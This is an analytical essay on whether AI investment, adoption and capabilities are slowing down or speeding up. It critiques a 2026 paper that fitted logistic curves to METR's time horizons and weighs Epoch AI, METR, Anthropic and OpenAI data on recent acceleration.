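Worldwide investment in AI grew by about a quarter in 2024, to $253 billion, and then more than doubled in 2025, to $581 billion. Growth accelerated in both dollar and percentage terms. Investment had fallen in both 2022 and 2023, so an analyst who looked only at investment at the end of 2023 could have concluded that the boom was over.

The computing equipment that much of this money buys has grown more steadily. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that average rate, companies would have added the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in the latest year and fewer than 4 million the year before. The percentage growth rate is constant and the amount added more than triples every year, so growth is exponential, with no sign of an inflection point.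 The power capacity of AI data centres has reached 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

The revenue and capital spending of AI companies have also grown roughly exponentially, as the essay on AI's missing y-axis noted. None of these series can grow this fast for long. Computing capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year grows almost 400-fold in five years, and no plausible budget could pay for that at close to today's prices. But nothing in the data indicates that the slowdown began in 2024.

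### Users are closer to a ceiling

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The number of users added each month rose throughout, from about 10 million to 33 million and then 50 million. The three doublings took about ten, six and eight months, so the percentage growth rate rose and then fell.

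This fits the lower half of an S-curve. If ChatGPT's weekly users kept doubling every eight months, three more doublings would bring them to 6.4 billion in October 2027. Only about 6 billion people use the internet, so user growth must slow a great deal before then, if it hasn't already.

Surveys of businesses disagree about how much room is left for AI use to grow. In the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, the share of organisations that use AI rose from 55 percent in 2023 to 78 percent in 2024, and Fudan University's summary of the new AI Index gives 88 percent for the latest year. The gain fell from 23 points to 10, and at most 12 points remain. By this measure, growth has already peaked, at about the time Jin and colleagues estimated.

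The United States Census Bureau asked firms of all sizes a stricter question, whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in the autumn of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. By that measure, business adoption was still at an early stage. A company where one department tries a chatbot can count as a user in the first survey but not in this one, so how close adoption is to its ceiling depends largely on what counts as use.

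McKinsey's series also contains a false plateau. The share of organisations using AI reached 58 percent in 2019, then moved between 50 and 56 percent for four years. A logistic curve fitted in 2022 would have put the ceiling at a little over half of organisations. The share began to climb again after ChatGPT appeared.

### Is AI the last phase of the computer age?

Another argument for a coming slowdown rests on economic history instead of curve-fitting. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divides the past 250 years into five technological surges, which began with mechanised cotton in 1771, steam and railways in 1829, steel and electricity in 1875, oil and the car in 1908, and the microprocessor in 1971. Jin and colleagues cite her as a precedent for their use of logistic curves.

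Each surge lasts roughly half a century and has two halves. During installation, investors pour money into the new technology, build more infrastructure than anyone can yet use, and eventually cause a crash. During deployment, businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use what they built. Towards the end of the surge, the main markets are full, improvements to the core technologies bring smaller and smaller gains, and investors look for the next revolution.

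On this timetable the digital surge is now 55 years old. AI runs on its chips, networks and data, and many of the leading AI companies also led earlier stages of the digital economy. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez treats AI as a powerful development within the information revolution, not as a new revolution. In *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025), the investor Jerry Neumann compares AI with the shipping container, which arrived late in the age of oil and mass production. Containers transformed trade, but most of the gains went to the businesses and consumers who used cheap shipping rather than to investors in containers. If AI is similar, it will spread through an economy that already knows how to use computers, and the growth it brings will fade as the digital surge runs out.

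The argument depends on assigning AI to the old digital surge, and Perez's framework gives no clear rule for doing so. New surges usually grow out of the industries of the previous one. The microprocessor came from an electronics industry that made radios, televisions and military equipment, and in 1971 it could have been mistaken for a late refinement of that industry. The AI industry today also looks more like a surge in its installation phase than a mature one, with new companies, speculative money and a race to build infrastructure before demand is certain. Perez's framework is also based on only five surges, which she dated in hindsight. She has argued that the golden age that should have followed the digital surge's crash in 2000 has still not arrived, so the framework's timing can be off by decades.

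Even if the classification is right, we can infer little from it about how good AI will become, because Perez's theory is about the spread of technologies and the profits from them. Container shipping, for example, arrived late in its surge but went on improving for more than sixty years. The first successful container ship carried 58 containers in 1956, and the largest ships now carry about 24,000 standard-sized ones.

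### What followed earlier investment booms

Comparisons with past bubbles usually start with the British railway mania. Railway shares peaked in 1845, and construction peaked in 1847 at nearly 7 percent of national income. Spending on new lines then fell by more than half within three years, but passenger journeys grew from about 70 million in 1850 to more than 1.1 billion in 1900.

American telecoms companies went through something similar around 2000. They had laid far more optical fibre than they could use, partly because of a widespread claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Investment roughly halved after the crash, but traffic kept growing and gradually filled the spare fibre.

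Investment in both railways and fibre peaked long before their use did, so a crash in AI spending would be poor evidence that people had stopped finding new uses for AI. But a long slump in AI investment would leave much less behind. Railway cuttings and buried fibre last for decades, so later users could benefit from the overbuilding almost for free, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years and a company that wants a better model has to pay for another training run.

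### Full markets and better models

AI could keep becoming more capable, and people could do more with it, after the number of users stops growing. This happened with mobile phones. Rich countries already had about one mobile subscription per person by 2008, when smartphones had barely begun to spread, and most of what people now do with their phones came later. A similar shift to more demanding uses of AI wouldn't change the number of weekly users, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a person who gives a model a week of programming each count as one.

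Spending is more closely tied to capability because it pays for the next generation of models, but the same money can buy more over time. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) than xAI's Grok 4. Yet Stanford HAI reports that it achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, and credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Such gains could keep models improving for a while on a flat budget, though a smaller model catching up with a larger one doesn't show that the best models would still advance at the same pace.

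## Did AI capabilities pass an inflection point in 2025?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and levels off soon afterwards.

METR had used an earlier version of the same data to reach a very different conclusion. It reported that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge and colleagues point out that such forecasts already influence government policy and career choices, so it matters whether other curves fit the data equally well.

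### METR's appendix

Ge and colleagues write that METR also fitted logistic curves, found inflection points far in the future, and therefore ruled out an early plateau. They cite Appendix D.1 of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, but it contains no logistic fit or inflection date. METR fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the horizons of 11 leading models. The straight line and the hyperbola fitted badly, while the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96 with only two parameters.

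METR considered fitting a logistic curve but decided against it because it thought that, with so few models, the extra parameters would probably fit noise in the data rather than improve the forecast. The early part of a logistic curve also looks almost the same as an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, METR wrote, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

So METR left open the possibility of a plateau, but said nobody could date one from data that had not started to bend. The disagreement is over whether the data had started to bend by the end of 2025, and that depends on how one measures the distance between a curve and a data point.

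### Minutes or logarithms

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log(horizon) = β₀ + β₁ × release date

On this scale, when a model's horizon is twice what the line predicts, the error is the same size whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared errors in the horizon itself, not its logarithm. A curve that predicts half the actual horizon is then off by one second for GPT-2 and by more than an hour for GPT-5.

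Ge and colleagues do not print their curve's ceiling, but their other results determine it fairly well. A logistic curve with its midpoint on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of about 3 hours 25 minutes and a time scale w of about four months reproduces their reported error almost exactly. It passes close to the recent models and misses the early ones by huge factors:

| Model | METR's horizon | Horizon on the curve (approximate) | Miss in minutes | Miss as a factor |
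|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 0.03 | about 10,000 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 20 seconds | 4 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 128 minutes | 9 | 1.1 |

Because the fit squares each error, the 9-minute miss for GPT-5 counts tens of thousands of times as much as the miss for GPT-2. The fit therefore describes 2024 and 2025, and data from earlier years barely affect it. The early part of the curve is nearly exponential and doubles about every three months, whereas METR found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and 2025.

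The same models would not give an inflection in 2025 if they were fitted on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve on that scale starts as a straight line and can only bend downwards, but METR's points bent slightly upwards, if at all. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, lay significantly above the long-run trend. The best-fitting logistic curve would therefore bend so late that it looks straight over the whole period. This may be what Ge and colleagues meant by inflection points far in the future, though METR never reported any.

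Logarithms suit these data better than minutes. Least squares works best when the typical error is about the same size all along the curve, and METR's horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. For GPT-4 that is a few minutes, but for GPT-5 it is more than an hour below the estimate and more than two hours above it. A fit in minutes gives the most weight to the long horizons, although they have by far the largest errors in minutes.

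Focusing on recent models could reveal a slowdown that a trend starting with GPT-2 would hide, but it leaves very few data points. Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and they largely determine the fit's three adjustable numbers. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model on the list, had a much longer horizon than any of the 15. Adding it to the same fit, with horizons measured in minutes, would probably move the inflection to the end of the data or beyond.

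The data do not single out exponential growth either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries four shapes for the growth of AI ability: a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve with a ceiling. They lead to very different forecasts but fit METR's data almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

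### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a reason growth could have looked exponential until now and still be about to stop. In their view, AI companies first improved their models by adding data and making the models larger, until this became too expensive. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. They think reasoning replaced data and model size as the source of growth just as gains from those were running out, and that it improved very fast because it was new.

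Their two-part model expresses this as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues multiplied the two terms because reasoning can't exist without a strong base model, and a strong base model becomes much more useful with reasoning. They fitted the formula to METR's records of which tasks each model solved.

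In this fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while the exponential keeps accelerating.

This contradicts their single logistic curve. That curve stood at about 2.7 hours in November 2025. An exponential starting from the same point and doubling every seven months would reach about 5.6 hours in early July 2026. The two-part model would be near that level too, far above the single curve's ceiling of 3 hours 25 minutes. If the two-part model is right, the horizon did not pass its inflection point in 2025 and would do so around the middle of 2026.

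The dates for the two components are also poorly supported. The last clearly non-reasoning model on the list is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed inflection in base ability. Almost every later model combines the two abilities, so METR's data hardly show how base ability developed on its own. Slower base progress with faster reasoning progress would produce much the same horizons as steady base progress with a smaller contribution from reasoning. The inflection in reasoning is dated more than six months after the last data point, so it is an extrapolation.

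Ge and colleagues compare the fits by their average squared error:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, logistic components | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, spline components | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponential components | 2,875 | 54 |

(The typical miss is the square root of the error. A spline is a flexible curve made of short polynomial pieces.)

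The last row shows why these scores can't be used to rank the shapes. The two-part model with exponential components turns into METR's exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have fitted at least as well. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the task results and then scored it in minutes. METR's exponential minimises errors in logarithms. Only the single logistic curve minimises the quantity in the table, so it would have had an advantage even if its shape were no better.

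Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, and that every score is in-sample. They still take the gap in scores between the versions with logistic and exponential components as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. That comparison is somewhat fairer because they fitted both versions the same way, but the score in minutes again depends mostly on a few recent models.

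### Multiplying S-curves

The paper's mathematical argument concerns a simpler model, in which any number of technologies multiply together. Each technology follows a logistic curve of the same steepness, and their midpoints are evenly spaced, at least two time scales apart. Ge and colleagues prove three things about the product:

- Before the first midpoint, it grows almost exponentially. With three technologies, its percentage growth rate is three times that of one technology alone.
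- Between the first midpoint and the last, it keeps growing steeply, but the percentage growth rate declines as one technology after another levels off.
- After the last midpoint, it is always at more than a quarter of its ceiling. From then on it can at most quadruple, however long one waits.

On its own, the steep growth in the middle period could look like an exponential that will continue. The theorem shows that it could instead come from a series of technologies that each run out, with a plateau after the last one.

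But the percentage growth rate of such a product can't rise. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, and since the rate of each logistic curve only falls, the sum falls too. With three equal technologies, growth starts at three times the rate of a single one, drops to about twice the single rate when the first technology has levelled off, and continues down towards zero. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the product can therefore only follow a straight line or bend downwards.

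Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up in percentage terms. METR's 2025 paper found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20 percent faster than over the whole period since 2019, and later measurements have widened the difference. A model that only multiplies logistic curves with fixed ceilings can't describe this acceleration.

The fitted two-part model can, at least for a while, because of the 1 inside the bracket. Suppose γ₂ is 20, so that fully developed reasoning multiplies the horizon by 21. While reasoning is still weak, the 1 makes up most of the bracket, and even a doubling of reasoning ability has little effect:

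| Reasoning ability (share of its ceiling) | Bracket | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | |
| 2% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 4% | 1.8 | 29% |
| 8% | 2.6 | 44% |
| 16% | 4.2 | 62% |

A logistic curve initially doubles at nearly regular intervals, so the rows are roughly equal steps in time and the bracket's percentage growth rises. That growth peaks when reasoning reaches about 18 percent of its ceiling, then declines.

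The theorem leaves out the term that lets the fitted model match the recent acceleration. It also doesn't show whether a plateau is coming, because the plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed. Growth could continue if each new technology arrived before the previous one levelled off. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model must level off unless there is another advance on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely such an advance is.

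### The next three models

A logistic curve that has already passed its inflection point is a risky forecast, because its ceiling is only twice its level at that point. The single curve was at about 1 hour 43 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June 2025. If it was right, the best models would never get far beyond 3 hours 25 minutes.

| Model | METR's 50% time horizon | Task suite | Multiple of the curve's ceiling |
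|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | old | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | new | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, tested in March 2026) | at least 16 hours | new | at least 4.7 |

Opus 4.5 passed Ge and colleagues' ceiling before they published it. Their preprint is dated 9 February 2026, eleven weeks after Anthropic released the model, and METR's January 2026 table already included Opus 4.5.

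METR's estimates are too rough for one model to refute a curve. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were half the estimate, it would fit under the fitted ceiling. But METR found that the errors in its estimates are highly correlated between models, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's estimated horizon. Such an error would also have raised the ceiling, and Opus 4.5 would still be above it.

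Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are much harder to reconcile with the fitted curve, although METR measured them on a different set of tasks. In January 2026, it replaced its suite of about 170 tasks with one of 228. The change hardly affected Opus 4.5, whose horizon on the new suite was 293 minutes after a later correction, but GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214 in METR's January table. If the whole curve rose by as much as GPT-5's horizon did, its ceiling would be about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the horizon of Opus 4.6.

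METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the new suite has too few tasks that long. The size of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is therefore unknown. The forecast still fails, because it required the horizon to stay at a few hours.

Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger step for AI than going from 3 minutes to 30. This counts against another possible defence, that the horizon jumped because tasks of several hours are not much harder for AI than shorter ones. Leading models took 19 months to get from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 29 minutes, but only 13 months to take the harder step from there to the nearly 5 hours of Opus 4.5. Neither Nguyen and Fithian nor METR uses release dates to calculate a horizon, so the method doesn't build in this acceleration.

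METR's long-run exponential was also too low. With a doubling time of seven months, it would have reached a time horizon of 5 to 6 hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had about twice that in February. Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four, driven by reasoning models.

The two-part model is harder to test. If its base component had almost finished growing by mid-2026, the model would level off at no more than about twice its level then, or roughly 11 hours. Mythos Preview exceeded that, but if the change of suite also raised the two-part curve by half, the plateau would be at about 17 hours, where METR can no longer measure reliably. In the first half of 2026, when the two-part model still agreed with the exponential, the measured horizon grew much faster than the two-part model projected.

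### The bend at the moment of the forecast

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for S-curves that forecasters saw too early. Second place goes to forecasts, repeated year after year, that growth in new solar installations would level off. Third place goes to repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would start to fall more slowly. Alexander also charts the paper's curve with the next model released, which exceeded it.

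Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens. The airspeed record did so at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, after three or four generations of engines had each reached their limits. But he argues that growth need not flatten just when someone happens to make a forecast. To predict when it will, forecasters have to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist can forecast the end of an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to make a similar forecast from the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, or to accept a simple default rule for how long trends usually last.

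His examples can't show how often forecasts of a levelling-off are wrong, because he picked them for being wrong. A 1970s forecast of a limit to airspeed would not be among them, because it would have been right. The criticism also fits the single logistic curve better than the two-part model, which includes an idea about what drives progress but has no data on computing power, training methods or costs.

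Ge and colleagues write that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They offer a plausible alternative without claiming that it is a reliable forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. On this reading, getting the date of the inflection wrong does limited damage to their case.

But they also make a stronger claim in their abstract, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, although they concede in the introduction that data alone can't rule out either alternative. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) keeps the caveat about forecasts, but its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is unqualified. That title could still turn out to be literally true, because the time horizon has recently grown faster than the exponential METR fitted in 2025, but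 faster growth would not support a forecast of a plateau.

### What is left of the paper's claims

Later data contradict the estimated inflection point of June 2025, at least for METR's time horizon. The estimate depended on fitting the curve to horizons measured in minutes and on using data that ended five days before Opus 4.5 was released. Within months, the best models had horizons several times the ceiling the curve implied. A logistic curve fitted to the longer series could still have an inflection point, but it would have to come later, and the ceiling would have to be much higher.

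The warning against trusting the exponential has held up better. A good fit to past horizons does not show that growth will continue, and METR's appendix had already made much the same point about predicting a plateau. Ge and colleagues add a specific way growth could stop. A few techniques, each with its own limit, could together produce growth that looks exponential until the last one is exhausted. The horizons measured so far are compatible with this if the limits are much higher than the paper's fits suggested.

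The forecast for the period after July 2026 is still partly unsettled, because METR's original chart ended with Mythos in May. METR's November 2026 update shows some capabilities still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. If progress levelled off only on those tasks, it might not show up on a chart that mostly measures software tasks with checkable answers.

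## Are AI capabilities speeding up or slowing down now?

Jin and colleagues, like Ge and colleagues, scored their curves on the same data they had used to fit them. In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test, fitting eight curves to the early part of each data series and scoring how well they predicted the later part. On three of four measures of capability, progress had sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. The test could have revealed a slowdown, but none of the eight curves has a ceiling, so it did not compare an S-curve with the others.

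### Eight curves, four measures

Two of the measures are the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the horizon so that a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two measures, each of which combines results into a single score. One covers several sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to research questions, and the other covers WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

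The curves, from slowest to fastest growth, were these:

| Curve | Speed of progress | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant | No |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant within each group | Yes |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Changes once at most | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | Rises slowly | No |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year | No |
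| Power law | Rises as a power of time | No |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage | No |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

Two of the curves could have shown a slowdown, because their later line could be less steep than their earlier one. Epoch AI restricted the others to constant or rising speed.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed over the following six months. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the misses again until it reached the end of the series. For the other series, the first cutoff fell between January 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI chose the six-month horizon in advance because it was long enough to count as a forecast but short enough to test with only a few years of data. It also checked whether dropping a single model would change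 which curve predicted best. In one version of the analysis, it interpolated values for the days between record-setting models so that a company could not make progress appear to accelerate by releasing models more often. The main results held in every version.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved 2 to 3 times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

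The models fit almost equally well, so it is unclear what kind of acceleration took place. Two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and has since held its new pace, while a quadratic or exponential curve would mean that it speeds up every year. The models predict almost the same scores six months ahead, but their predictions for 2030 are far apart.

The winning curve was also chosen with hindsight. By 2026 Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had mattered, and fitted a separate trend line to them. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to do so, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model that September. Scoring a curve on later data guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't make up for choosing the curve after seeing the data.

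WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's restrictions may explain this, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a moderate change of pace.

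### Three measures that resemble one another

The three measures that accelerated all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Agreement among these three measures is therefore weaker evidence about AI in general than agreement among tests of more varied skills, such as coding, negotiation and medical judgement.

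Critics have also suggested that part of the acceleration comes from changes in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, most of them in coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning. If these separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the older benchmarks did, a small improvement in AI produces a larger rise in scores, and the trend steepens once scores depend mainly on the new benchmarks. The ECI corrects for such differences by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction is exact only if scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic shape. METR's suite has a similar transition from its shortest tasks, which take people seconds or a few minutes, to its longer ones. These changes in the tests could explain why the two measures steepen at about the same time, although it is hard to see how they could account for a trend two to three times as steep.

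### Doubling times and index points

METR published doubling times for three periods in January 2026, using both its old suite of tasks and the new one:

| Models included | Old suite (95% interval) | New suite (95% interval) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
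| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(For models before 2023, the new-suite column uses results from the old suite.)

The periods overlap, so the contrast between early and late growth is larger than the table suggests. Growth speeds up on both suites, but how much depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It later reduced its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 to 293 minutes, which would slightly lengthen the shortest doubling time.

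A more recent figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, which is slower than the 17-fold growth in the last row of the table. The difference may not reflect a real slowdown, because METR has changed its tasks again, and the previous change moved the doubling time by about as much. The safest reading is that the horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as often as before.

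The ECI sped up at a similar time. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, up from about 8 before, an increase of roughly 90 percent. Its later estimate, for the period since late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The small difference could come from the choice of benchmarks or the starting date. All three estimates are well above the rate before 2024.

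### One history on two scales

Steady gains in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress. At the usual rate of 5 ECI points per doubling, 8 points a year means a horizon that doubles every seven and a half months, and 14 points a year means one that doubles every four months or so. These are close to the doubling times METR measured. (They don't independently confirm METR's figures, since the rate of 5 points per doubling comes from models that had been scored both ways.)

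Nguyen and Fithian found a more direct link. Their statistical model gives each AI an ability score based on which of METR's tasks it solves and how hard those tasks are for AI. When they rescaled these scores and plotted them on METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's time horizons matched the ability scores more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons.

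METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability, much like the ECI, but expressed in hours of human working time. That conversion produces the exponential, because each equal step in ability multiplies the length of the task. This seems plausible from everyday experience, since a slightly harder problem can easily take a person three times as long.

The better scale depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how much work can be handed to AI may care about hours, because people are paid by the hour. An ability score is more useful for judging how fast AI is getting better at solving problems. The speed of progress has not peaked on either scale. On the ability scale, it rose once, in 2024, and has been roughly constant since, while on the hours scale it has risen all along.

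### Where the two scales come apart

Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so within that range, greater ability doesn't correspond to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian checked that allowing for this improved their predictions. They repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the model to the rest and predicted which of the omitted tasks each AI would solve. Their predictions scored better than those from a simpler version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used.

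The largest corrections apply to AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95 percent confidence intervals. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length, though the difference looks like almost two doublings on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. If anything, their result strengthens the case for a real acceleration, because the easy stretch comes early in the record.

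The result also means that future changes in the chart could be misleading. METR's earlier suite contained tasks that take humans up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty for AI rises with human time beyond that. Once models master 30-hour tasks, the horizon will jump if 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for them, and stall if they are much more difficult. In either case AI's ability could be improving at the same speed as before, so a bend in the horizon needs checking against an ability score before anyone treats it as a peak.

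### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The change of pace in 2024 is fairly well supported. The evidence for another change since late 2025 is much less clear, and most of it comes from one company.

Benjamin Todd's spring 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own capability index. The model was on trend, though, according to outside estimates of its ECI score. A reader then pointed out that those estimates were converted from Anthropic's index. The same score can be ahead of Anthropic's trend and in line with the industry's if Anthropic had been behind. Todd thought such catching up was one of the likelier explanations, along with chance and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training.

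Todd also proposed a test. If Mythos was that far ahead, its horizon at 80 percent reliability should be about 6 hours. The version of METR's chart that Ramez Naam reproduces shows it at 4 hours.

METR has since studied Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, the company's index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimates that, overall, the pace for well-defined tasks about doubled between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3), and it attributes most of the change to AI's help with research.

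Unreleased models considerably strengthen the case for acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

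METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement in AI's usefulness because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it.

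Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one company. If Anthropic started from behind, it could have doubled its rate of improvement while the industry's best model improved at a nearly constant rate. Once Anthropic takes the lead, it can keep up that pace only if the industry's frontier speeds up too.

Todd found the same complication in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

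### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

All of these measures rely on tests. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared them with records of what AI agents achieve in daily work at AI companies. Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success increased much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

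The size of the gap matters for anyone planning to replace researchers with AI, but on its own it is not evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down. If real tasks always lagged behind the benchmark by a factor of 33, or five doublings, agents would reach any given task length 20 months later on real tasks at four months per doubling, but progress would be just as fast. Some of the gap was also predictable, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

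A widening gap would be more serious, because it would mean that benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report on which Naam draws, gives these success rates for tasks that agents did on their own:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

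By October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they could complete with a success rate of around a quarter to a third had more than doubled in seven months.

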